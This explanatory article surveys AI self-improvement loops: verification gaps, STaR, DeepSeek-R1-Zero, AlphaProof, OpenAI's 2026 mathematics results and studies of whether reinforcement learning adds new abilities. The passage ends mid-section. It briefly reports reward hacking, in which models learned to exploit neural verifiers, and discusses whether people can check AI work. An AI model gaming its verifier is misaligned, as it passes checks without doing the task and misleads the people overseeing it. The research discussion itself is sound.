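However, there is evidence that models overlook some of their own errors. More accurate models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or their own family. Verifiers brought larger gains when they judged answers from other families, and the gain shrank as the verifier's own answers became more similar to those of the model it judged. Part of this advantage may arise because the models a strong verifier judges in other families are often weaker, which leaves more errors to find. Even so, the pattern suggests that models miss errors in their own answers that a different model could catch.

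Verifying an answer seems to use many of the same abilities as producing one. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own solutions can improve its problem solving about as much as training it to solve problems directly.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers have used the term "generation-verification gap" for at least three things. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in large sudokus. A factual gap resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can prefer better writing than it can produce, as a reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. Davidson and colleagues studied facts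 because aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively and reasoning ability is hard to trace to particular training examples.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten versions of each. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences. At each stage of training, they tested whether the models could state the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was still close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training. The training loss, the standard measure of how well a model fits its data, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

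When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the invented ones but remained much better at recognising them. The researchers also tested an update by replacing the answer in every training sentence, so that a different substance cured the disease. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was false, and new information in the real world often arrives without an explicit correction either. A model trained in a loop on its own verdicts would probably keep making this error.

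Commercial models showed similar patterns. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of the right scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve its recall. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 also showed traces of the multi-verse state. When asked about a song's position in the American music charts, they were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week.

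If GPT 5.4 had the same error rates on its own guesses, filtering would raise its accuracy on those scores from 50% to about 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, whereas in a loop the model produces the wrong answers itself. A model that answers "London" when asked for the capital of France will probably accept "London" when asked to check it, even if it would reject "Madrid". This difference may help explain why the gap was close to zero in the trivia results. The tests also differed in how well the training data covered their facts, which affects whether a gap exists at all. In their framework, Davidson and colleagues treat judging a user's suggestion and judging the model's own output as separate cases, and they did not test whether selection improves the model's own output.

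### Is evaluation generally easier?

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), have debated whether evaluation is easier than generation in general. They mostly focused on whether people can safely delegate research to AI systems, but the question of whether evaluation is easier also arises for any self-improvement loop in which a person or a language model verifies the answers.

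In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that the argument from complexity theory is close to circular, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He offers a counterexample from outside NP. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial (it could just print a single word), but no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. According to Grinnell College's *Program Verification* (2007), this means that people can prove some programs correct but cannot fully automate the process for all of them.

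Christiano replied that most people's intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from ordinary work, where it is easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to tell that a piece of software is useful than to build it. He has also pointed out that checking a new theory in physics is far easier than thinking of it. A customer who receives a program that stops but is too convoluted to understand can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

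This reply works when the generator can supply evidence along with its answer. Another example from the discussion concerns numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but checking the number alone may require factoring it, which is very hard. If the person who made it also provides the two primes, the check is easy. A proof checker works the same way, because the generator has to write out every step. For many everyday questions, nobody knows what such evidence would look like.

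The hardest case in the debate was showing that a program has no security flaw. Wei gives the example that any layperson can quickly verify that a website works. A few clicks may show that its pages load, but not that no input will ever expose its users' passwords. The verifier has to consider every possible input, because an attacker needs only one that works. Wentworth concludes that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. A programmer can stick to methods she understands, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author wrote.

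Christiano agreed that this is true of arbitrary software. But he argued that once someone claims to have found a flaw, checking the claim is usually easy, so AI systems could find flaws and people could confirm them. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that he would find it much easier to judge whether a bug reported by a model is real than to find the bug himself. Wentworth doubted that such claims are always easy to check, and noted that people would often fail to notice when they are not. Christiano answered that in software, people can settle the question by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries in a contest for deceptively written code and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

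A participant in the discussion also pointed out that fixing every reported flaw does not show that none remain. If a program has three flaws and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each, the reviewer will find all three only about half the time.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth described how this disagreement leads to different views on delegation. He argued that most goods in his house are probably bad in ways he has never noticed, so their makers have little reason to improve them. Outsourced code has a similar problem, because stating exactly what it should do can take as much work as writing it. Several readers objected that this shows only that verification is hard, while Christiano's claim was that it is *easier* than generation. They argued that someone who cannot identify the best refrigerator would have even more trouble building it. One also said the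 post misrepresented Christiano's views.

The objection is logically fair, but a self-improvement loop depends on how often the verifier passes right and wrong answers from the generator used in the loop, not just on how much effort verifying takes. A reviewer might judge an essay in a tenth of the time it took to write and still approve its persuasive errors along with its sound arguments. Christiano's examples give good reason to think that a verifier will often pass a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones when the generator has to show its work. Wentworth's argument is strongest where a single hidden flaw is enough to make an answer bad. A fast, readable and well-tested program can still have a security hole, and if it passes review, a model trained on approved programs would learn from it.

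## What have loops with an exact verifier achieved?

Testing whether a maths answer matches an answer key, or whether a formal proof is valid, is much easier than testing whether a program is secure. Four systems built between 2022 and 2025 show what a generate-and-verify loop can do when the verifier is exact, and how much people still had to supply.

### Learning from an answer key

By 2022, researchers knew that language models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first, but few datasets contained worked reasoning to train on. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own. They started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights, and repeated four steps:

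1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each question in the training set.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, give the model the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep that too if it works, but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and start again with the new model.

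The method uses hints because a model learns nothing from questions it always fails. When GPT-J learned to add numbers without hints, it generally did badly on numbers of one length until it did well on numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, or to 68.8% without hints. It reached 60.0% when trained to give the answers directly. Both methods used the same questions and answer key, so most of the 12.5-point difference probably comes from reasoning the model wrote itself. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

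The answer key verifies the answer exactly but does not check the reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a guess is right a fifth of the time. If GPT-J had known 21% of the answers at the start and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 36.6%, and more than four in ten of the explanations that passed would have done so by luck. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied answers made this problem worse, because more bad reasoning ended in a right answer. They also found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin to improve even on addition.

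A later paper, *EpiCaR* (2026), notes that training this way often also harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler loop on larger models. They used ReST^EM, the Google DeepMind method whose scores on programming problems got worse after the first round. They dropped the hints because, in early tests, hints had led to many solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. They sampled 32 solutions to each competition problem in MATH and 64 to each programming problem in APPS, then kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

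The larger of Google's PaLM 2 models gained 6.3 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. Its pass@k also rose for every k the researchers tested. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, but accuracy on new MATH problems rose only from 41.0% after two rounds to 41.9% after three, and accuracy on new APPS problems fell in the second round. APPS had 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH, which may be why the model overfitted sooner on it. Repeating the loop still helped somewhat on MATH, since a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%.

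Singh and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on about 5,000 MATH questions, one using a human solution to each question and the other using a correct solution the model had written itself. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write. However, a smaller PaLM 2 model improved more from training on the larger model's solutions than from training on its own. The larger model had solved more of the problems, so it could provide examples that the smaller one could not.

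### Reinforcement learning from a base model

The gains from these early loops were small by later standards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger gain. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained to imitate human-written answers, the usual next stage. They skipped that stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

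At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers against an answer key, or ran the code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. It gave a second reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the right places. The GRPO algorithm then gave each answer an "advantage".

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

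Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format. Without the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Zelikman and colleagues used hints because of this same limit.

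Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer to each question raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it increasingly revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Some of the improvement depended on the researchers' decision to double the maximum answer length late in training, when both accuracy and length jumped.

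The before-and-after comparison is unusually clear because the model started from a known base and saw no human solutions during reinforcement learning. But the comparison alone doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or learned to use old ones more reliably.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it scored only 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions. To make its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers collected thousands of the model's correct solutions, and people and another model rewrote them to be more readable. They then trained the model in several further stages, some of which relied on human preferences. DeepSeek-R1's score on the instruction test rose to 83.3%, but its score on AIME rose by less than two points, to 79.8%. The extra human guidance mattered much more for making the model usable than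 for its competition maths.

Guo and colleagues used exact rules to check solutions wherever they could. They avoided using neural networks to verify reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit them. This is called reward hacking, which means passing a verifier's check without doing what the check was meant to test. They also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. They conclude that the main requirements are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, and they expect reinforcement learning to be able to solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively. Their results support this mainly for problems with short answers or runnable code.

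### Searching for formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can verify the proofs that DeepSeek's researchers left out. A mathematician writes a theorem in Lean's formal language and proves it with a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. Lean checks the whole argument, so a final answer that is right by chance doesn't pass without a valid proof.

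AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Lean as the verifier in a loop much like AlphaGo Zero's. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements.
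2. An agent searches for a proof of each statement, choosing tactics in much the way that AlphaGo Zero chose moves.
3. Lean checks the result, and reinforcement learning makes successful choices more likely.
4. The improved agent searches again and can prove statements it could not prove before.

The translations don't all have to be faithful. If the translator turns "every even number greater than 2" into "every even number", the agent works on a different theorem from the one the author intended. But Lean still checks proofs of that theorem correctly, so the agent can learn from the result.

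AlphaProof also trains while attempting a hard problem. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes how the system generates many related problems and learns from them before returning to the original. For instance, a variant of a theorem about all whole numbers might concern only the powers of 2. An easier variant might teach the agent a useful step even when every attempt at the original fails. This training improves the model by changing its weights, although the purpose is to solve one problem.

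At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that it solved four together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, which was equivalent to a silver medal (Nature Asia, 2025). AlphaProof did not work under quite the same conditions as the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

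### How much of the improvement is "self"?

In all four systems, the model wrote nearly all the solutions it learned from. The other ingredients came mostly from outside:

| System | Problems | Basis for the verdict | Human-written solutions | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 9,741 commonsense questions; 7,473 maths problems | Answer keys, also used for hints | About ten examples for each task | GPT-J, trained on text |
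| ReST^EM | 7,500 maths and 2,342 programming problems | Answer keys and test cases | A few examples in the prompt | PaLM 2, trained on text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 80,000 in maths, programming, science and logic | Answer keys and test cases | None during reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3-Base, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| AlphaProof | About 1 million, translated into 80 million statements | The rules of Lean | Formal proofs from Lean's library | A network trained on code and mathematics |

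Loops with an exact verifier came to need fewer human solutions. STaR generated thousands of explanations from ten examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with no examples. But the collections of problems became much larger, and so did the amount of text used to train the base model.

Pretraining is the hardest of these inputs to separate from the model's own contribution. Guo and colleagues write that the training data for their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of worked reasoning. They think this is why the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They also found that the web pages they had collected unintentionally included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned indirectly from them.

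Verifiers can take a lot of human work too. Answer keys, and often tests for programs, depend on problems that have already been solved. When DeepSeek's researchers prepared programming problems for DeepSeek-R1, they had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, but they still needed existing submissions to choose the tests. They used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

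Lean depends much less on solved problems. People designed its rules and wrote its library of definitions, but once those exist, Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. When AlphaProof generates variants of a hard problem, it supplies both the new problems and their solutions. Of the four systems, it comes closest to improving without human help, though it still starts from a problem a person chose and a network that learned from human mathematics.

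It is therefore more useful to measure how much the loop added when the outside inputs stayed the same than to estimate what percentage of the final ability is the model's own work, which would be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, STaR scored about 12 points higher than training on the answers alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME over its base model, but the researchers also added problems and answer keys. They did not report what the same base model would have scored after training directly on those answers.

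### Research mathematics in 2026

Frontier models have since moved beyond school competitions to research-level problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of such problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of an earlier version of the set in a single run. On a revised version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the company's latest flagship model, reports a score of 98% (97.6% in OpenAI's table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum). The reproduced table gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

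OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and solutions in the earlier version. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, held back the other 20. OpenAI's access is a reason for some caution, but it probably can't explain much of Astra's result. A score of 97.6% means only about one failure on a set of that size. If the revised set has a similar share of held-out problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of those too.

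Open problems are a harder test because they have no answer key. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing questions. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The model also drew on earlier human work. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

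On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a different, unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent produced nearly all of them in response to a single prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had used a large group of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding a solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took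 17.

Much of the October collection remains unchecked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more.

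Mathematicians have only begun to work through the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version.

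Even with a Lean proof, readers still have to establish that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, that the result is new and that it matters. For example, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written argument (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof mathematicians have been trying to understand is not the one Lean verified.

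Outsiders have had even less to examine for some later claims. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it.

### Why the recent results are only indirect evidence

These achievements are what we would expect if loops with exact verifiers worked very well, but they don't show how much the loops contributed, because OpenAI has not published how much each stage of training added. In its announcement, OpenAI says Astra's abilities come from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra could be better at mathematics because it trained on better text, practised on more problems with exact verifiers, learned from solutions written by experts, or uses more computation per question. To separate these causes,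 researchers would have to start from the same base model and change one at a time.

OpenAI claims that an internal model resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests that training, and not just a longer search, played a large part. But outsiders can't tell from the claim what the model trained on or what judged its answers.

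Success in mathematics does not have to come from formal verification. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof, it wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no proof checker during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI credited recent advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation during the test, but did not publish the details.

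AlphaProof's network learned from proofs that Lean had accepted, but Lean had a different role in the 2026 results. In OpenAI's account of the ten Astra results, the model found the arguments before writing them in Lean. Checking a finished proof makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't improve the model that found it. The proofs would become part of a self-improvement loop if OpenAI used them to train a later model.

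The October release is also a selection. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, and did not publish the prompts or the model's name. The model's success rate can't be found by dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems, which gives about 9%, because some solved problems may not have been worth publishing and some published solutions may be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also release the problems its model failed to solve.

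It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of its own problems, a task that people mostly did in all four earlier systems.

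## Does the loop teach new abilities or bring out ones the model already had?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on AIME could have come from learning new mathematical abilities or from becoming more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If a loop only makes a model more reliable, it should stop producing gains once the model gives its best answers every time.

There is also a general argument that a model can't teach itself anything new. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, states that no calculation on some data can add information about whatever the data describe. Let Z be a fact about the world, X the model's weights, and Y any text or new weights computed from X alone. Then

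I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model's weights hold nothing about the population of a certain village, neither does anything it writes, and training on its own writing can't supply the figure.

### Where new information comes from

harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined a model that writes short stories and trains on the best of them. harsimony argued that the filter sets the ceiling. Once the stories are so good that the filter can't tell the very good from the excellent, improvement stops.

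The essayist Gwern replied that the filter is often a side issue, and that he prefers to ask where new information comes from. In Go, computation can take the place of new data, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. Strictly speaking, this adds no information, because a computer with unlimited time could derive perfect play from the rules. But a real program has limited time, so having the rules is far from enough for it to play well.

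By contrast, the gender of a French noun is a convention, so a model can't work it out by reasoning if its training contained no hint of it.

Yet Gwern also described a case in which a small version of GPT-3 became much better at translating French after training on a larger version's translations of simple sentences, which contained very little information about French. His explanation was that the small model could already translate but did not reliably identify which task a text called for, and the extra training fixed that. He thought training on a majority vote worked the same way. If a model gives the same answer in 11 of 20 attempts, training it on that answer adds no information about the world, but can still remove some bad habits. Gwern called this a trick that "only works once", because repeating it does not help a model that already gives its best answer.

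harsimony answered that self-play has a filter too, namely the opponent. A program soon beats an opponent who moves at random, and after that its wins tell it nothing. A beginner who always loses to a superhuman opponent learns nothing from the results either. Gwern pointed out that this depends on how the program learns. One that looks only at results gets nothing from a string of defeats, but one that studies the opponent's moves gets about 80 examples of expert play from every game. RLVR mostly resembles the first program, because it rewards whole answers as right or wrong. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, resembles the second.

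The information objection applies fully only to a closed loop. With an answer key, each verdict adds information from outside the loop. Suppose a model guesses that an unfamiliar French noun is feminine and a dictionary marks the guess wrong. French has only two genders, so the noun must be masculine, and training can store that fact in the model. But a pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the outcome is predictable. If the model fails 99% of the time, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits.

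### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of hidden knowledge into a mathematical theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that a closed loop can't create information but argue that it can still make knowledge easier to use.

Their theory starts with a self-reward, r_self(y | x), which is a score for an answer y to a problem x that comes from the base model alone. It could be the model's verdict on its own answer, or some measure of its confidence. Sharpening means training the model to give the answer with the highest self-reward:

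ŷ(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x)

In most of their results, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. This score is easy to compute for any one answer, but finding the answer with the highest score can be very hard, because the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts its solution with "Let" 60% of the time and "First" 40% of the time. After "Let", it divides its probability evenly among ten different solutions, so each has a probability of 6%. After "First", it writes the same solution 90% of the time, which gives that solution a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with "Let" and produces one of the 6% solutions.

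One way to find the better solution is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Sharpening by fine-tuning does this for a set of training problems, then trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. After this one-time search, the model tends to give in one attempt the kind of answer that used to take many. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its tree search in the same way.

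The other method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. As with any reward, the best new model is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). Here r is the logarithm of the old probability π, so the new probability is proportional to

π · exp(log π / β) = π^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to about 66% and the second falls to about 24%. Sharpening therefore improves the model if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, it makes the model less accurate and more confident in the wrong answer.

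It therefore takes experiments to find out whether a model's likeliest answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 answers to each problem and choosing the one with the highest probability. This often did better than always picking the likeliest next token. They then trained some of the models on the chosen answers, which could carry much of the benefit over into the weights, at least on the tasks they tried.

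Huang and colleagues also prove that the fine-tuning method works when the base model gives good answers enough probability, a condition they call coverage. But they prove that reinforcement learning can do without coverage if the algorithm deliberately explores answers the model would seldom try. Ordinary RLVR mostly samples from the model as it is, so it may depend on coverage much more than methods that explore this way.

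### Base models given hundreds of attempts

If RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, a base model should be able to solve whatever the trained model solves, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after training. Their maths experiments mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained versions of these models with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers.

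The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures. Their study was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

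An example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But the base model has the higher pass@k when k is 14 or more. With 256 attempts, it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

Something like this seems to have happened when Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for two smaller Qwen2.5 models, whose accuracy improved without any gain in pass@k at large k, even on the training problems. This is a drawback for a generate-and-verify loop, because the next round can select only from answers the model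 still produces.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base models' correct answers. A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by chance, especially over hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the harder AIME problems, they found valid reasoning in five of the six base-model cases they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

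Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained models fell behind because their answers had become too repetitive. Raising the randomness of the trained models' sampling to match the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still came out ahead at large k. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped only a little.

Distillation gave the clearest contrast. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. So the test can detect when a model has learned to solve more problems, and it did not detect this in the study's RLVR models.

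Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR-trained models remain "bounded by" their base models, and their pass@k curves support this for the models they tested. They also make the stronger claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base model, but part of their evidence is an analysis of responses to just two problems. They leave open whether much more training would change the result. RLVR's narrowing effect may not extend to every loop, since ReST^EM raised pass@k at every k its developers tested.

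### Problems the base model did not solve

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. If they are right, earlier training runs may have stopped too soon. Testing this requires problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts, and the usual benchmarks contain very few of them.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark of such problems. They started with 53,682 competition-style maths problems and removed those with ambiguous formats and those that a 7-billion-weight reasoning model could solve within 16 attempts. They sampled from the rest and kept only problems for which a stronger OpenAI model could reproduce the listed answer, since a wrong answer key would make a problem look impossible. They then gave each of 21 open models 1,024 attempts at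 each remaining problem. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve, and 41 that all 11 base models failed to solve.

They also had to make sure that each failure came from the model and not from the checker. Common checking programs reject "5, 3, 4" when the key lists "3, 4, 5", or reject a correct boxed number because the word "Answer" does not come before it. Such errors lower a score by a few points on an ordinary test, but they could account for a large share of the problems in a benchmark made entirely of failures.

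For each trained model, the benchmark uses the problems its base model failed on. The main measure is the expansion rate:

expansion rate = problems solved by the trained model but not by the base model / all problems

Each model gets k attempts per problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also define a shrinkage rate for the opposite case, where the base model solves a problem and the trained model does not. On a set where the base model solved nothing, the shrinkage rate is zero and the expansion rate equals the trained model's pass@k.

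The RLVR-trained models, including Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the model from *ProRL*, did poorly even with 1,024 attempts. This counts against the strongest reading of the *ProRL* result, but the test is harsh for a model with 1.5 billion weights, because the screening had already removed every problem that a much larger reasoning model could solve in 16 attempts. Prolonged training might have taught the small model to solve many easier problems that its base model could not, and this benchmark would not show it.

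### How much an untrained model appears to improve

Mayilvahanan and colleagues count any correct answer to one of these problems as an expansion. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this rule by giving Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 recent AIME problems, then repeating the test without training the model in between. The model failed on 25 problems the first time but solved 7 of them the second time, an apparent expansion rate of 28%.

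In all seven cases, exactly one of the 128 new answers was correct. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has about a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. So about a quarter of such problems will move from "unsolved" to "solved" by chance alone.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false expansions. But when Xu and colleagues compared every pair of 11 separate evaluations of the same untrained model, the stricter rule still gave an average expansion rate of 5.8%. One of their self-trained models had a rate of 4.8% under this rule, so its apparent gain was no larger than the noise.

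They replaced the rule with a statistical test. For each problem, they pooled the untrained model's 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts and tested whether the trained model's success rate in 128 attempts was higher than chance would explain, correcting for the number of problems tested. If the baseline has no successes, two successes in the trained model's 128 attempts are enough, because chance would put both among those attempts less than 1% of the time. As a check, they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. The test found no improvement in any of them.

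They then compared several ways of choosing what the model trains on. Each run had three rounds of 256 problems, and all runs drew on the same set of training problems. One method kept solutions that matched an answer key, as in STaR. Another kept solutions that agreed with the model's own majority vote. A third used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also trained the model on correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. The table shows how many AIME problems the model got better at solving, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts. For methods with three runs, it gives all three results.

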